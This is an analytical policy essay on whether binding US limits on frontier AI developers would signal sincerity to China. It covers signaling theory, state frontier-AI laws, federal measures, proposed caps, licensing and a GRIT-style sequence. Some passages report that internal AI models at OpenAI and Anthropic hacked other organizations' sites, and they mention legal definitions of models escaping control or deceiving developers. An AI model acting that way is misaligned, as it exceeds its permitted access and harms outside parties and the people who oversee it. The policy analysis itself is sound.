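# Binding limits on US frontier AI developers as a signal of sincerity to China

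## Background: Chinese suspicion of American AI safety proposals and the idea of a costly signal

Many Chinese officials and analysts suspect that American warnings about dangerous AI are a way to hold China back. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote in *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease") that Washington must prove that AI safety rules bind its own companies before the two countries can have a substantive discussion. One proposal is for the United States to put binding limits on its leading developers, meaning restrictions that are enforced by law or government order and that a company cannot lift by itself. For example, Congress might cap the computation used to train a model, or forbid models that can automate AI research. It could do so whatever China does, or only if China accepts a matching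 limit. The hope is that China would find American warnings more believable from a government that had slowed its own companies.

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model caused alarm in Washington in the summer of 2026. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that Kimi K3 showed the gap was narrowing, although Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report that the model trails the strongest American ones. Cai also cited a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States in 2025 was about 23 times China's, which excludes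 Chinese state funding. The American developers are therefore ahead, but by a small enough margin that any proposal to slow them down also affects their competition with China.

American safety proposals reached China alongside export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and some AI services. In Cai's account, the first Trump administration targeted particular firms, above all Huawei, which it placed on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American suppliers need a license to serve. In 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to the chips and manufacturing equipment that any Chinese frontier model depends on, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory. The second Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if a quarter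 of the revenue went to the US government, and a month later it relaxed the licensing rules. The news story *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the administration began to require licenses for sales to buyers in third countries whom it suspected of passing chips on to China.

A Chinese reader has some reason to connect the chip rules with the safety warnings, because some of the same Americans supported both. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the 2022 controls in part to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity) at Oxford. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on warning about AI, also campaigns for strict chip controls. In May 2026 it published a policy paper with a scenario in which the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing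 of AI rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the paper. Four months after the paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to control its pace. A second Guancha article, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), focused on his conditions, which were that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows and should meanwhile tighten controls on chips and on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese state media have every incentive to read Anthropic uncharitably, but the company does openly say that it wants an American lead.

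Official US language has been blunter. The first line of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". A consensus text from a dialogue that October, which the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) published, lists the plan alongside chip restrictions and additions to the Entity List.

American companies and the US government have also restricted who may use American models. In 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, citing national security. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials worry that someone could turn Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, against their country, and that they ask why China may not use it for ordinary purposes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department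 restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company then withdrew both, as the podcast The American Roulette recounted in *Claude最强模型被禁*. The government soon reversed course, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide by 1 July. The episode showed that Washington can stop a leading model, but it can hardly have reassured Beijing, because the restriction was based on nationality.

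Chinese critics call all this containment, meaning the use of chip controls, rules and alliances to stop China's technological rise. On that reading, a safety proposal is a more polite form of the same policy. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Beijing Daily (北京日报) called it a Cold War script in *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). Huang Jingyang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gives a more interesting version in an interview that Huxiu (虎嗅网) published as *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环* (2026). The site's summary describes Amodei's plan as a contest over who gets to define AI safety. Yet Huang grants that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have always believed AI is dangerous. As Huang tells it, they reason that people with both technical knowledge and good morals should control AI, and should therefore get the most advanced systems first. If Huang is right, evidence that Americans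 fear AI would reveal little about US intentions, because a government that fears AI may still want to dominate. China would need to see that the United States is willing to accept the same restraint it asks of China.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue covers testing practices and communication about serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic matter even as they trust each other less.

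More expressions of concern would probably not help. Suppose an American president tells Xi Jinping that advanced AI could escape human control and that both countries ought to slow down. A president who believed this would say it, but so would one who did not believe it and only wanted China to slow down. Xi could not tell from the statement which president he was dealing with. Such a statement is cheap talk, because the speaker gives up no more by making it when it is false than when it is true. Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that, in general, people cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have an incentive to bluff.

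A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice for an insincere actor to copy. The size of the sacrifice matters less than the difference between what sincere and insincere actors would give up. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that the goodwill gesture its Chinese contacts most wanted was the removal of Chinese companies from the Entity List, which they presented as a small concession for Washington. Removal would be a real sacrifice only if Washington wanted to hold those companies back, so China could learn something about American intentions from it. The case for binding American developers has the same structure. A government that feared AI would accept slower progress at home for the sake of safety, while a government that only wanted to beat China would refuse.

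In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of signaling cost, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek observed that they differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. Each difference has two possible values, which makes four combinations, so the theory was missing two kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was apparently the first work to apply all four to AI policy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals for "situations of low trust".

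*Tying hands* penalizes the sender only if it breaks its word. If a president publicly promises to hold American developers to a compute cap, a ceiling on the computation they may use, the penalties are embarrassment abroad and attacks at home, and they come only if the administration later drops the cap. When Anthropic rewrote a central safety pledge under competitive pressure, the subject of AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, one visible penalty was criticism from people such as Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. A company that can amend its own promise is only weakly bound by it, which is a large part of the argument for using law.

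The sender bears *sunk costs* at the start and cannot recover them whatever happens next. CSET's examples include licensing requirements and large public facilities for testing AI. If the United States built a licensing system for frontier models and put its developers through it, the money and time spent could not be recovered even if Washington abandoned the limit a year later.

*Installment costs* fall in the future, and the sender must bear them whether or not it keeps its word or anyone responds. CSET's examples include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers. A compute cap that relied on such accounting would bring inspections and paperwork year after year. Quek points out that the sender may stop bearing these costs, a weakness that sunk costs cannot have. Unless stopping would itself hurt the sender, installment costs need to be combined with some tying of hands.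 American statutes have the same weakness, since a later Congress can repeal them.

*Reducible costs* are the least intuitive of the four. The sender pays now and gets something back by keeping its word. Quek compares them to an undergraduate who takes graduate courses to show that an interest in doing a PhD is serious. For AI, CSET suggests investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. Imagine that American developers had to make that investment before an if-then requirement took effect, that is, a rule naming a dangerous capability and the safeguard or halt that must follow once a model shows it. Developers who kept to the rule would find compliance cheaper, because they could tell sooner when a model was approaching the line. For developers who ignored it, much of the spending would be wasted. (Not all of it, since interpretability has commercial uses too.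 The example is not a pure one.)

Few real measures involve only one kind of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an installment cost. A statutory compute cap would likewise combine the expense of setting it up, the yearly burden of running it and the political damage from repealing it. Applying the scheme to AI is further complicated because Quek's cases from world politics concern threats, where a state is tempted to appear more determined than it is. A state that wants to reassure a rival has to convince it that it does not intend to harm or dominate it, and may be tempted to exaggerate its harmlessness. Quek's definitions cover promises as well as threats, but the theory has been applied less to promises.

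Beijing also has to see the limits as a burden on US developers. Analysts at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance regard Anthropic's safety work as a narrative that strengthens its market position. Cai notes that American startups fear safety rules that only large companies could afford. A Chinese observer who shares these views might see a demanding licensing law as a favor to the biggest American developers.

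### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about binding limits often mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether the limits would make AI safer, whether they would make the United States lose its lead, and whether they would change Chinese beliefs.

A measure can place a heavy burden on a country and still do nothing for safety. A compute cap, for example, reduces danger only if danger depends on compute and developers cannot reach the same abilities another way, such as through better algorithms. Restrictions can even reduce safety. Several of Asia Society's Chinese contacts argued that American chip controls do so by leaving Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing. They have a reason to say this, since they would like more chips, but the mechanism is plausible.

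It is equally unclear how binding limits would affect the American lead. According to Guancha, Amodei fears that the United States will restrain itself heavily in the belief that China will follow, but that China will not, and will gain the geopolitical advantage. President Trump opposed any slowdown in the same week, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow down by themselves if they think their models are dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability is good business anyway. If Sacks is right, at least some limits would barely reduce the lead.

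They would also make poor signals, because a company would adopt them for profit. Amodei's condition has a similar problem. A slowdown that preserves the American lead is easier to win support for in Washington, but a government intent on containment could also readily accept it, so China would learn little from it. A convincing limit probably has to put some of the lead at risk. A larger sacrifice is not necessarily better, though, since a very large one might persuade China and still be a mistake.

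Chinese beliefs could change without changing Chinese policy. Beijing might conclude that the Americans were sincere but keep racing, out of ambition or doubt that the sincerity would outlast the next election. Chinese opinion also varies. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the AI Action Plan came out, where a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Those people already take the danger seriously, so an American limit might matter to them mainly as something to cite when their colleagues bring up that line.

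## The limits already in force and the limits proposed

As of December 2026, no American law limits how much computation a frontier developer may use or how capable its models may be. Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, but only California's is in force. The federal government has a voluntary testing framework, which it refuses to publish. It has placed only one binding limit on a developer, the June 2026 restriction on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which lasted 18 days.

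### The state laws

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers and concern catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control.

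California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. With each new model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

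These are duties to disclose and to follow a process, and they set no caps. If a company finds that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, SB 53 requires it to summarize that finding but lets it release the model unless its own framework forbids it. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, so the law makes a company's promises enforceable. But the company writes the framework and may change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Making these changes public has some value, but the state can't stop a developer from dropping an inconvenient rule. For a company large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is also less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

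New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but this is only a registration requirement. Developers renew the statement every two years, and it lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, with nothing about the model.

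Illinois adds outside audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent firm every year to check its compliance. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether its model is safe enough to release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

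The Illinois law also costs developers little to obey, at least at first, which makes it a weak signal. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins advised developers that already comply in California and New York to expect no significant new spending for more than a year.

Legislators have twice tried to go further. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly signed that version after lawmakers had agreed to change it early in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York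 Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act repeals the earlier text and does not ban release.

The reporting duties also have a gap. Under the state laws, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' sites. If these incidents involved no injury or deception, the companies may have had no duty to report them to California. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan federal bill from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would count any loss of control, whether or not it caused injury.

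The state laws do not single out American companies. New York's applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a Chinese developer that passed both thresholds and offered its model there would have to file the same reports as OpenAI.

The federal government could still override these state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. By June 2026, according to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill would have temporarily pre-empted certain state AI laws. Congress had passed no such law by early December,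 and The Paypers reported in November that New York had opened registration for developers. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### The federal measures

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". He also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The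 order concerns hacking and includes no tests for loss of control or automated AI research. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Officials finished the framework that summer and have kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One of them is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited the exemption for classified information, among other grounds, for withholding it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement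 with the group in September.

Critics dispute that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that a company that has just seen a rival lose its best models is hardly free to refuse a government request. It cites OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic. OpenAI said that the government had asked for this, and Sam Altman called it bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

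Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who dislikes regulation in general, reaches a similar verdict. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) quotes him describing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that is more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The label describes OpenAI's experience fairly well, although a real licensing system would also have a published standard and a way to appeal. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 before officials had finished the framework, so the launch is evidence of the administration's informal power and not much evidence about the framework's terms.

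The framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) concludes that Chinese models in the United States face far fewer restrictions than American ones, and argues that Beijing's demand for rules that bind American companies is already mostly met. The second claim seems overstated, because the Chinese post that made the demand also called for public rules and third-party audits. The federal government has published no rules, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

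The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic is the only federal measure that fits the definition of a binding limit. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which can impose a license requirement on a single company without a general rule. The requirement of 12 June covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all customers to be sure of complying. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

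No state law gives officials that power. But the letter regulated only who could use the models, and did not prevent Anthropic from training a stronger one with American staff. The department could also withdraw the letter as easily as it had sent it, so the letter bound the company but not the government.

### Compute caps

Proposals for stronger limits come in four main designs. A compute cap is the simplest to write down, because it can be a single number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it soon, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft is written for an agreement led jointly by the United States and China, so its cap is a conditional limit, but Congress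 could put the same cap into American law without an agreement.

To see what such a number means, take a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about the size of the one that xAI assembled in 2024. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40% of that speed, and that training lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is the product of the four numbers:

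chips × FLOP per second × utilization × seconds = training FLOP

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

That is about three times the 10²⁶ threshold at which the state laws begin to apply. At present, developers that cross that threshold only have to complete paperwork. If Congress made the threshold a ceiling, this developer would have to stop after 29 days. Under MIRI's ceiling, it would have to stop after seven hours, since the full run is about 310 times that limit.

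A fixed cap on computation allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, the model that takes 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 months. Plausible halving times range from five to 14 months, so this could take between eight and 23 months. At the eight-month rate, the same model would take about five and a half years to fit under MIRI's much lower cap.

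The cap itself might change the pace of algorithmic progress. Developers would have a stronger reason to look for efficient methods, but they would lose the large experiments that show whether a method works at scale. It is hard to know which effect would be larger. A law could deal with the problem by lowering the cap on a schedule or letting an agency lower it, and MIRI's draft also prohibits some research on better algorithms.

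Other ways around a cap depend on what the law counts. The state definitions include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the line by splitting a training run into stages. They do not mention the computation used to train a stronger model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation. They also leave out the computation used to run a model after training, although many models do better on hard problems with more of it.

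### Capability caps

A capability cap bans the dangerous ability itself, so better algorithms do not weaken it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. The statement is a few lines long and does not specify how officials would recognize a forbidden project.

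Lawmakers would have to decide how to enforce a limit on a model's abilities, because nobody can fully know what a model can do until a developer has trained it. One approach is to test the model at intervals during training and halt the run when it passes a set score. The NSA's classified hacking tests show that the government can at least try to measure one dangerous ability, but developers and users often find further abilities after testing has ended. Lawmakers could instead ban an activity, such as training runs that AI systems design and launch without human approval. Inspectors could then check for approvals without measuring the model's intelligence.

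A ban on all automated AI research would interrupt work already under way, while a ban on only fully automated research might not interrupt anything yet. The Center for American Progress notes that one leading developer says its models already contribute to building their successors. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but the Center notes that the letter does not define the mechanism.

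### If-then requirements

Holden Karnofsky, who has advised AI companies and funders on safety, set out the if-then idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under one such rule, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must show before going ahead that ordinary users cannot get that help and that thieves cannot easily steal the weights. Until a model shows the ability, the rule requires little of the developer beyond testing.

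The frameworks California requires already contain rules of this kind, but each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. To turn these rules into binding limits, a legislature would have to write the thresholds and safeguards into the statute or give an agency the power to set them. The original RAISE Act moved in that direction by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But this legal standard was broad, so a developer and a prosecutor could easily have disagreed about whether a given model met it.

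A precise trigger would be easier to enforce but also easier to set too high. A government that only wanted to look restrained could pass an if-then rule with a condition it never expected to be met. An observer in Beijing would therefore need to see the tests and the threshold as well as the promise.

### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it acts, and the government can refuse. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model "Responsible AI Act of 2025" along these lines. Independent auditors would certify that a developer's safeguards were sufficient to prevent catastrophe, a judgment that Illinois does not require. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

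In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a milder version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would bar them from deploying a model if they refused, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach, so it would not itself block a dangerous model that had been tested.

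Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed voluntary safety testing that might later become a condition of release in the United States, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). He argued that the emergency action against Mythos and Fable had shown the need for predictable procedures. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, wants to move oversight from the security agencies to a civilian one "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress describes that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a proper framework. It thinks such a framework should let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

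If a developer needs the license only to release a model, it can go on training stronger models and using them internally, including to speed up its own research. Such a license would not have covered the models behind the incidents of July 2026, which were internal. A license to train would have covered them, but officials would have to decide before anyone could test the finished model, and would probably rely on the amount of computation used in training.

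### The limits compared

The entries for the four proposed designs assume that Congress would enact them as federal law.

| Limit | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who can lift it | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Training or releasing a frontier model; a safety incident | California's legislature, or Congress by pre-emption; each developer can rewrite its own framework | Frameworks and model reports; anonymized incident data each year from 2027 |
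| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same thresholds, for models developed or used in New York | The same, plus a duty to register | New York's legislature, or Congress; developers can rewrite their frameworks | Frameworks and model reports; anonymized incident data from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (registration from 2027, audits from 2028) | The same thresholds, for models developed or used in Illinois | The same, plus a yearly audit | Illinois's legislature, or Congress; developers can rewrite their frameworks | The same kinds of document, plus redacted audit reports |
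| Federal voluntary framework (in use, unpublished) | Developers that take part; open-weight models are exempt | An NSA decision that a model passes a classified hacking threshold | The president; a developer can decline, at some risk | Almost nothing, apart from delayed releases that companies choose to explain |
| Commerce directive (12 to 30 June 2026) | Anthropic | A Commerce Department letter citing national security | The Commerce Department | The models' withdrawal and return, but not the letter |
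| Compute cap (proposed) | Any developer with enough chips to exceed it | Training above a set number of FLOP | Congress, or an agency with power to change the number | Large data centers and their power use; the FLOP count only with inspection or reporting from the chips |
| Capability cap (proposed) | Any developer close to the banned ability | A test score, or a banned kind of research | Congress, or an agency that sets the definition | The law and the absence of releases; hidden internal models only with inspection |
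| If-then requirement (proposed) | A developer whose model shows the named ability | A test result | Congress; a developer can end a halt by adding the safeguard | The rule in advance; whether a model has met it only with access to the tests |
| Licensing (proposed) | Developers that want to release, or perhaps train, a covered model | A planned release or training run | The licensing agency case by case; Congress for the whole system | Permits and refusals, if the agency publishes them |

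## The view that the United States should bind its own developers first

Hardly anyone argues that the United States should limit its own frontier developers while China's remain unrestricted. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes PauseAI as the most extreme group that wants to stop AI progress, and even PauseAI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would sign.

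The nearest thing to a case for a full unilateral slowdown is *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026. It starts from the common American claims that US companies cannot slow down because China would overtake them, and that Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models. If the second claim is right, slowing the release of American models would also slow Chinese ones, without a treaty. The essay labels this argument speculation. Its evidence is mostly social media posts, including one researcher's rough estimate of how much Kimi K3 owes to American models.

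Even if the reasoning is correct, this would be an odd way to reassure China. The essay supposes that American developers could release models more slowly and keep their lead by continuing to make progress internally. To an observer in Beijing, the United States would appear to be keeping its best models to itself and leaving Chinese developers with less to learn from, which a government intent on containment would also gladly do.

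Most people who want the United States to go first favor smaller steps, such as disclosure rules, outside audits and tests of internal models. They also disagree about how much China should matter to the decision.

### Someone has to move first

In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about working on systems that would soon match his own programming. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates parts of it. Liu thought slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Five days before the post, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out an American pause for much the same reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress).

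If both sides reason this way, neither will stop, even if both would prefer to. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the same trap in the nuclear arms race. In a 1962 book he called it GRIT, a "graduated and reciprocated, unilaterally initiated, tension-decreasing system". One side makes a small concession without waiting for a deal, and makes a bigger one only if the other side responds. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of Osgood's rules:

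- The initiator takes larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
- The steps vary in kind and place, and include cultural, scientific and economic ones as well as disarmament.
- The opponent cannot predict a step before the initiator announces it.
- The initiator sincerely intends to reduce tension, since both allies and enemies will soon notice if it does not.
- The initiator announces each step publicly before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites some kind of reply.
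- The steps continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not reply or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.

Osgood also wanted the steps to be as easy to verify as possible, and he assumed that the initiator would keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, so no single concession could be fatal. He compared the process to courtship, in which each side watches the other and sometimes leads, sometimes follows. A conditional limit, by contrast, takes effect only after both sides have agreed. President Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is the usual example of GRIT in practice, though his national security adviser said he had not heard of the theory at the time.

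One could put together a GRIT sequence for AI from measures that people have already proposed:

1. The president announces a year of steps meant to lower tension over AI, and invites China to answer in whatever form it likes. On the same day the government publishes its secret testing framework.
2. The government requires frontier developers to test their best internal models every three months, and to publish the results and any serious incidents in English and Chinese.
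3. Inspectors move into the developers' offices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors get physical access to laboratories, and read-only access to messages and work logs, to check a joint slowdown. The United States could begin with its own inspectors and invite Chinese scientists for a limited visit.
4. If China has replied by then, for instance by publishing incidents at its own developers, the United States bans training runs larger than any so far for six months. If China has not replied, the United States keeps the earlier steps in place and tries a different small one, such as taking a Chinese company off the Entity List.

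GRIT fits AI imperfectly. Congress debates bills in public for months, so the surprises Osgood wanted would have to come from the president, whose orders a successor can cancel. The early steps are also small by design, so each is a weak signal. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, recommends starting with easy steps that suit each country's domestic priorities, and observes that most of them take little more than a statement by a leader, which is close to cheap talk. The best defense of GRIT on this point is that an insincere government could easily take one small step but would find it harder to keep taking them for a year, especially if China gave nothing back.

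One argument for the United States moving first comes from Freeman, who notes that reassurance often begins when the stronger party takes the initiative, and that in tense periods China has preferred to react to American moves. In May 2025, for example, both countries cut tariffs after the United States appears to have approached China. The leader in AI may also have less to lose than it thinks. Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly, through copying, distillation and reverse engineering, that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. But these leaks also make a leader easier to catch once it slows down. How much the United States would lose by moving first depends on the size of its lead and on how China gains on it.

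### The charge of a double standard

Chinese critics say that the United States writes AI rules for other people. A law binding American developers would answer that criticism more directly than a speech. Tsinghua CISS similarly wants both governments to bring their policies and actions into line with their stated aims. American restraint is unlikely to reassure China if it comes with new restrictions on China. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown had this problem because he also requested tighter chip controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that he also asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' remote access to data centers abroad.

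In a September 2026 report, the Center for American Progress calls Yuyuantantian's demand for rules that bind American companies "mostly already achieved". It cites the Illinois audits and the restricted releases of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and adds that state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over a hacking incident in July and that some members of Congress want hearings. It also expects the government will eventually have to publish its testing framework.

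The Chinese post, in the translation the Center quotes, asks more specifically that the United States first investigate its own companies, then publish the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms" and have third parties audit them. The phrase probably refers to how Anthropic identifies users and decides whom to refuse, because the post also complains that the company treats users in different regions differently.

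On that reading, the American measures fit the demand poorly. State investigations of OpenAI partly meet the call for the United States to investigate its own companies, although the Center could not tell whether the federal government was investigating too. But the state frontier laws do not require a company to explain how it screens customers by nationality. The Illinois auditors will check compliance with a law about catastrophic risk, so they would have no reason to examine Anthropic's rules for Chinese users. The federal framework was still secret at the end of October, and it can hardly prove anything to Beijing while it remains so.

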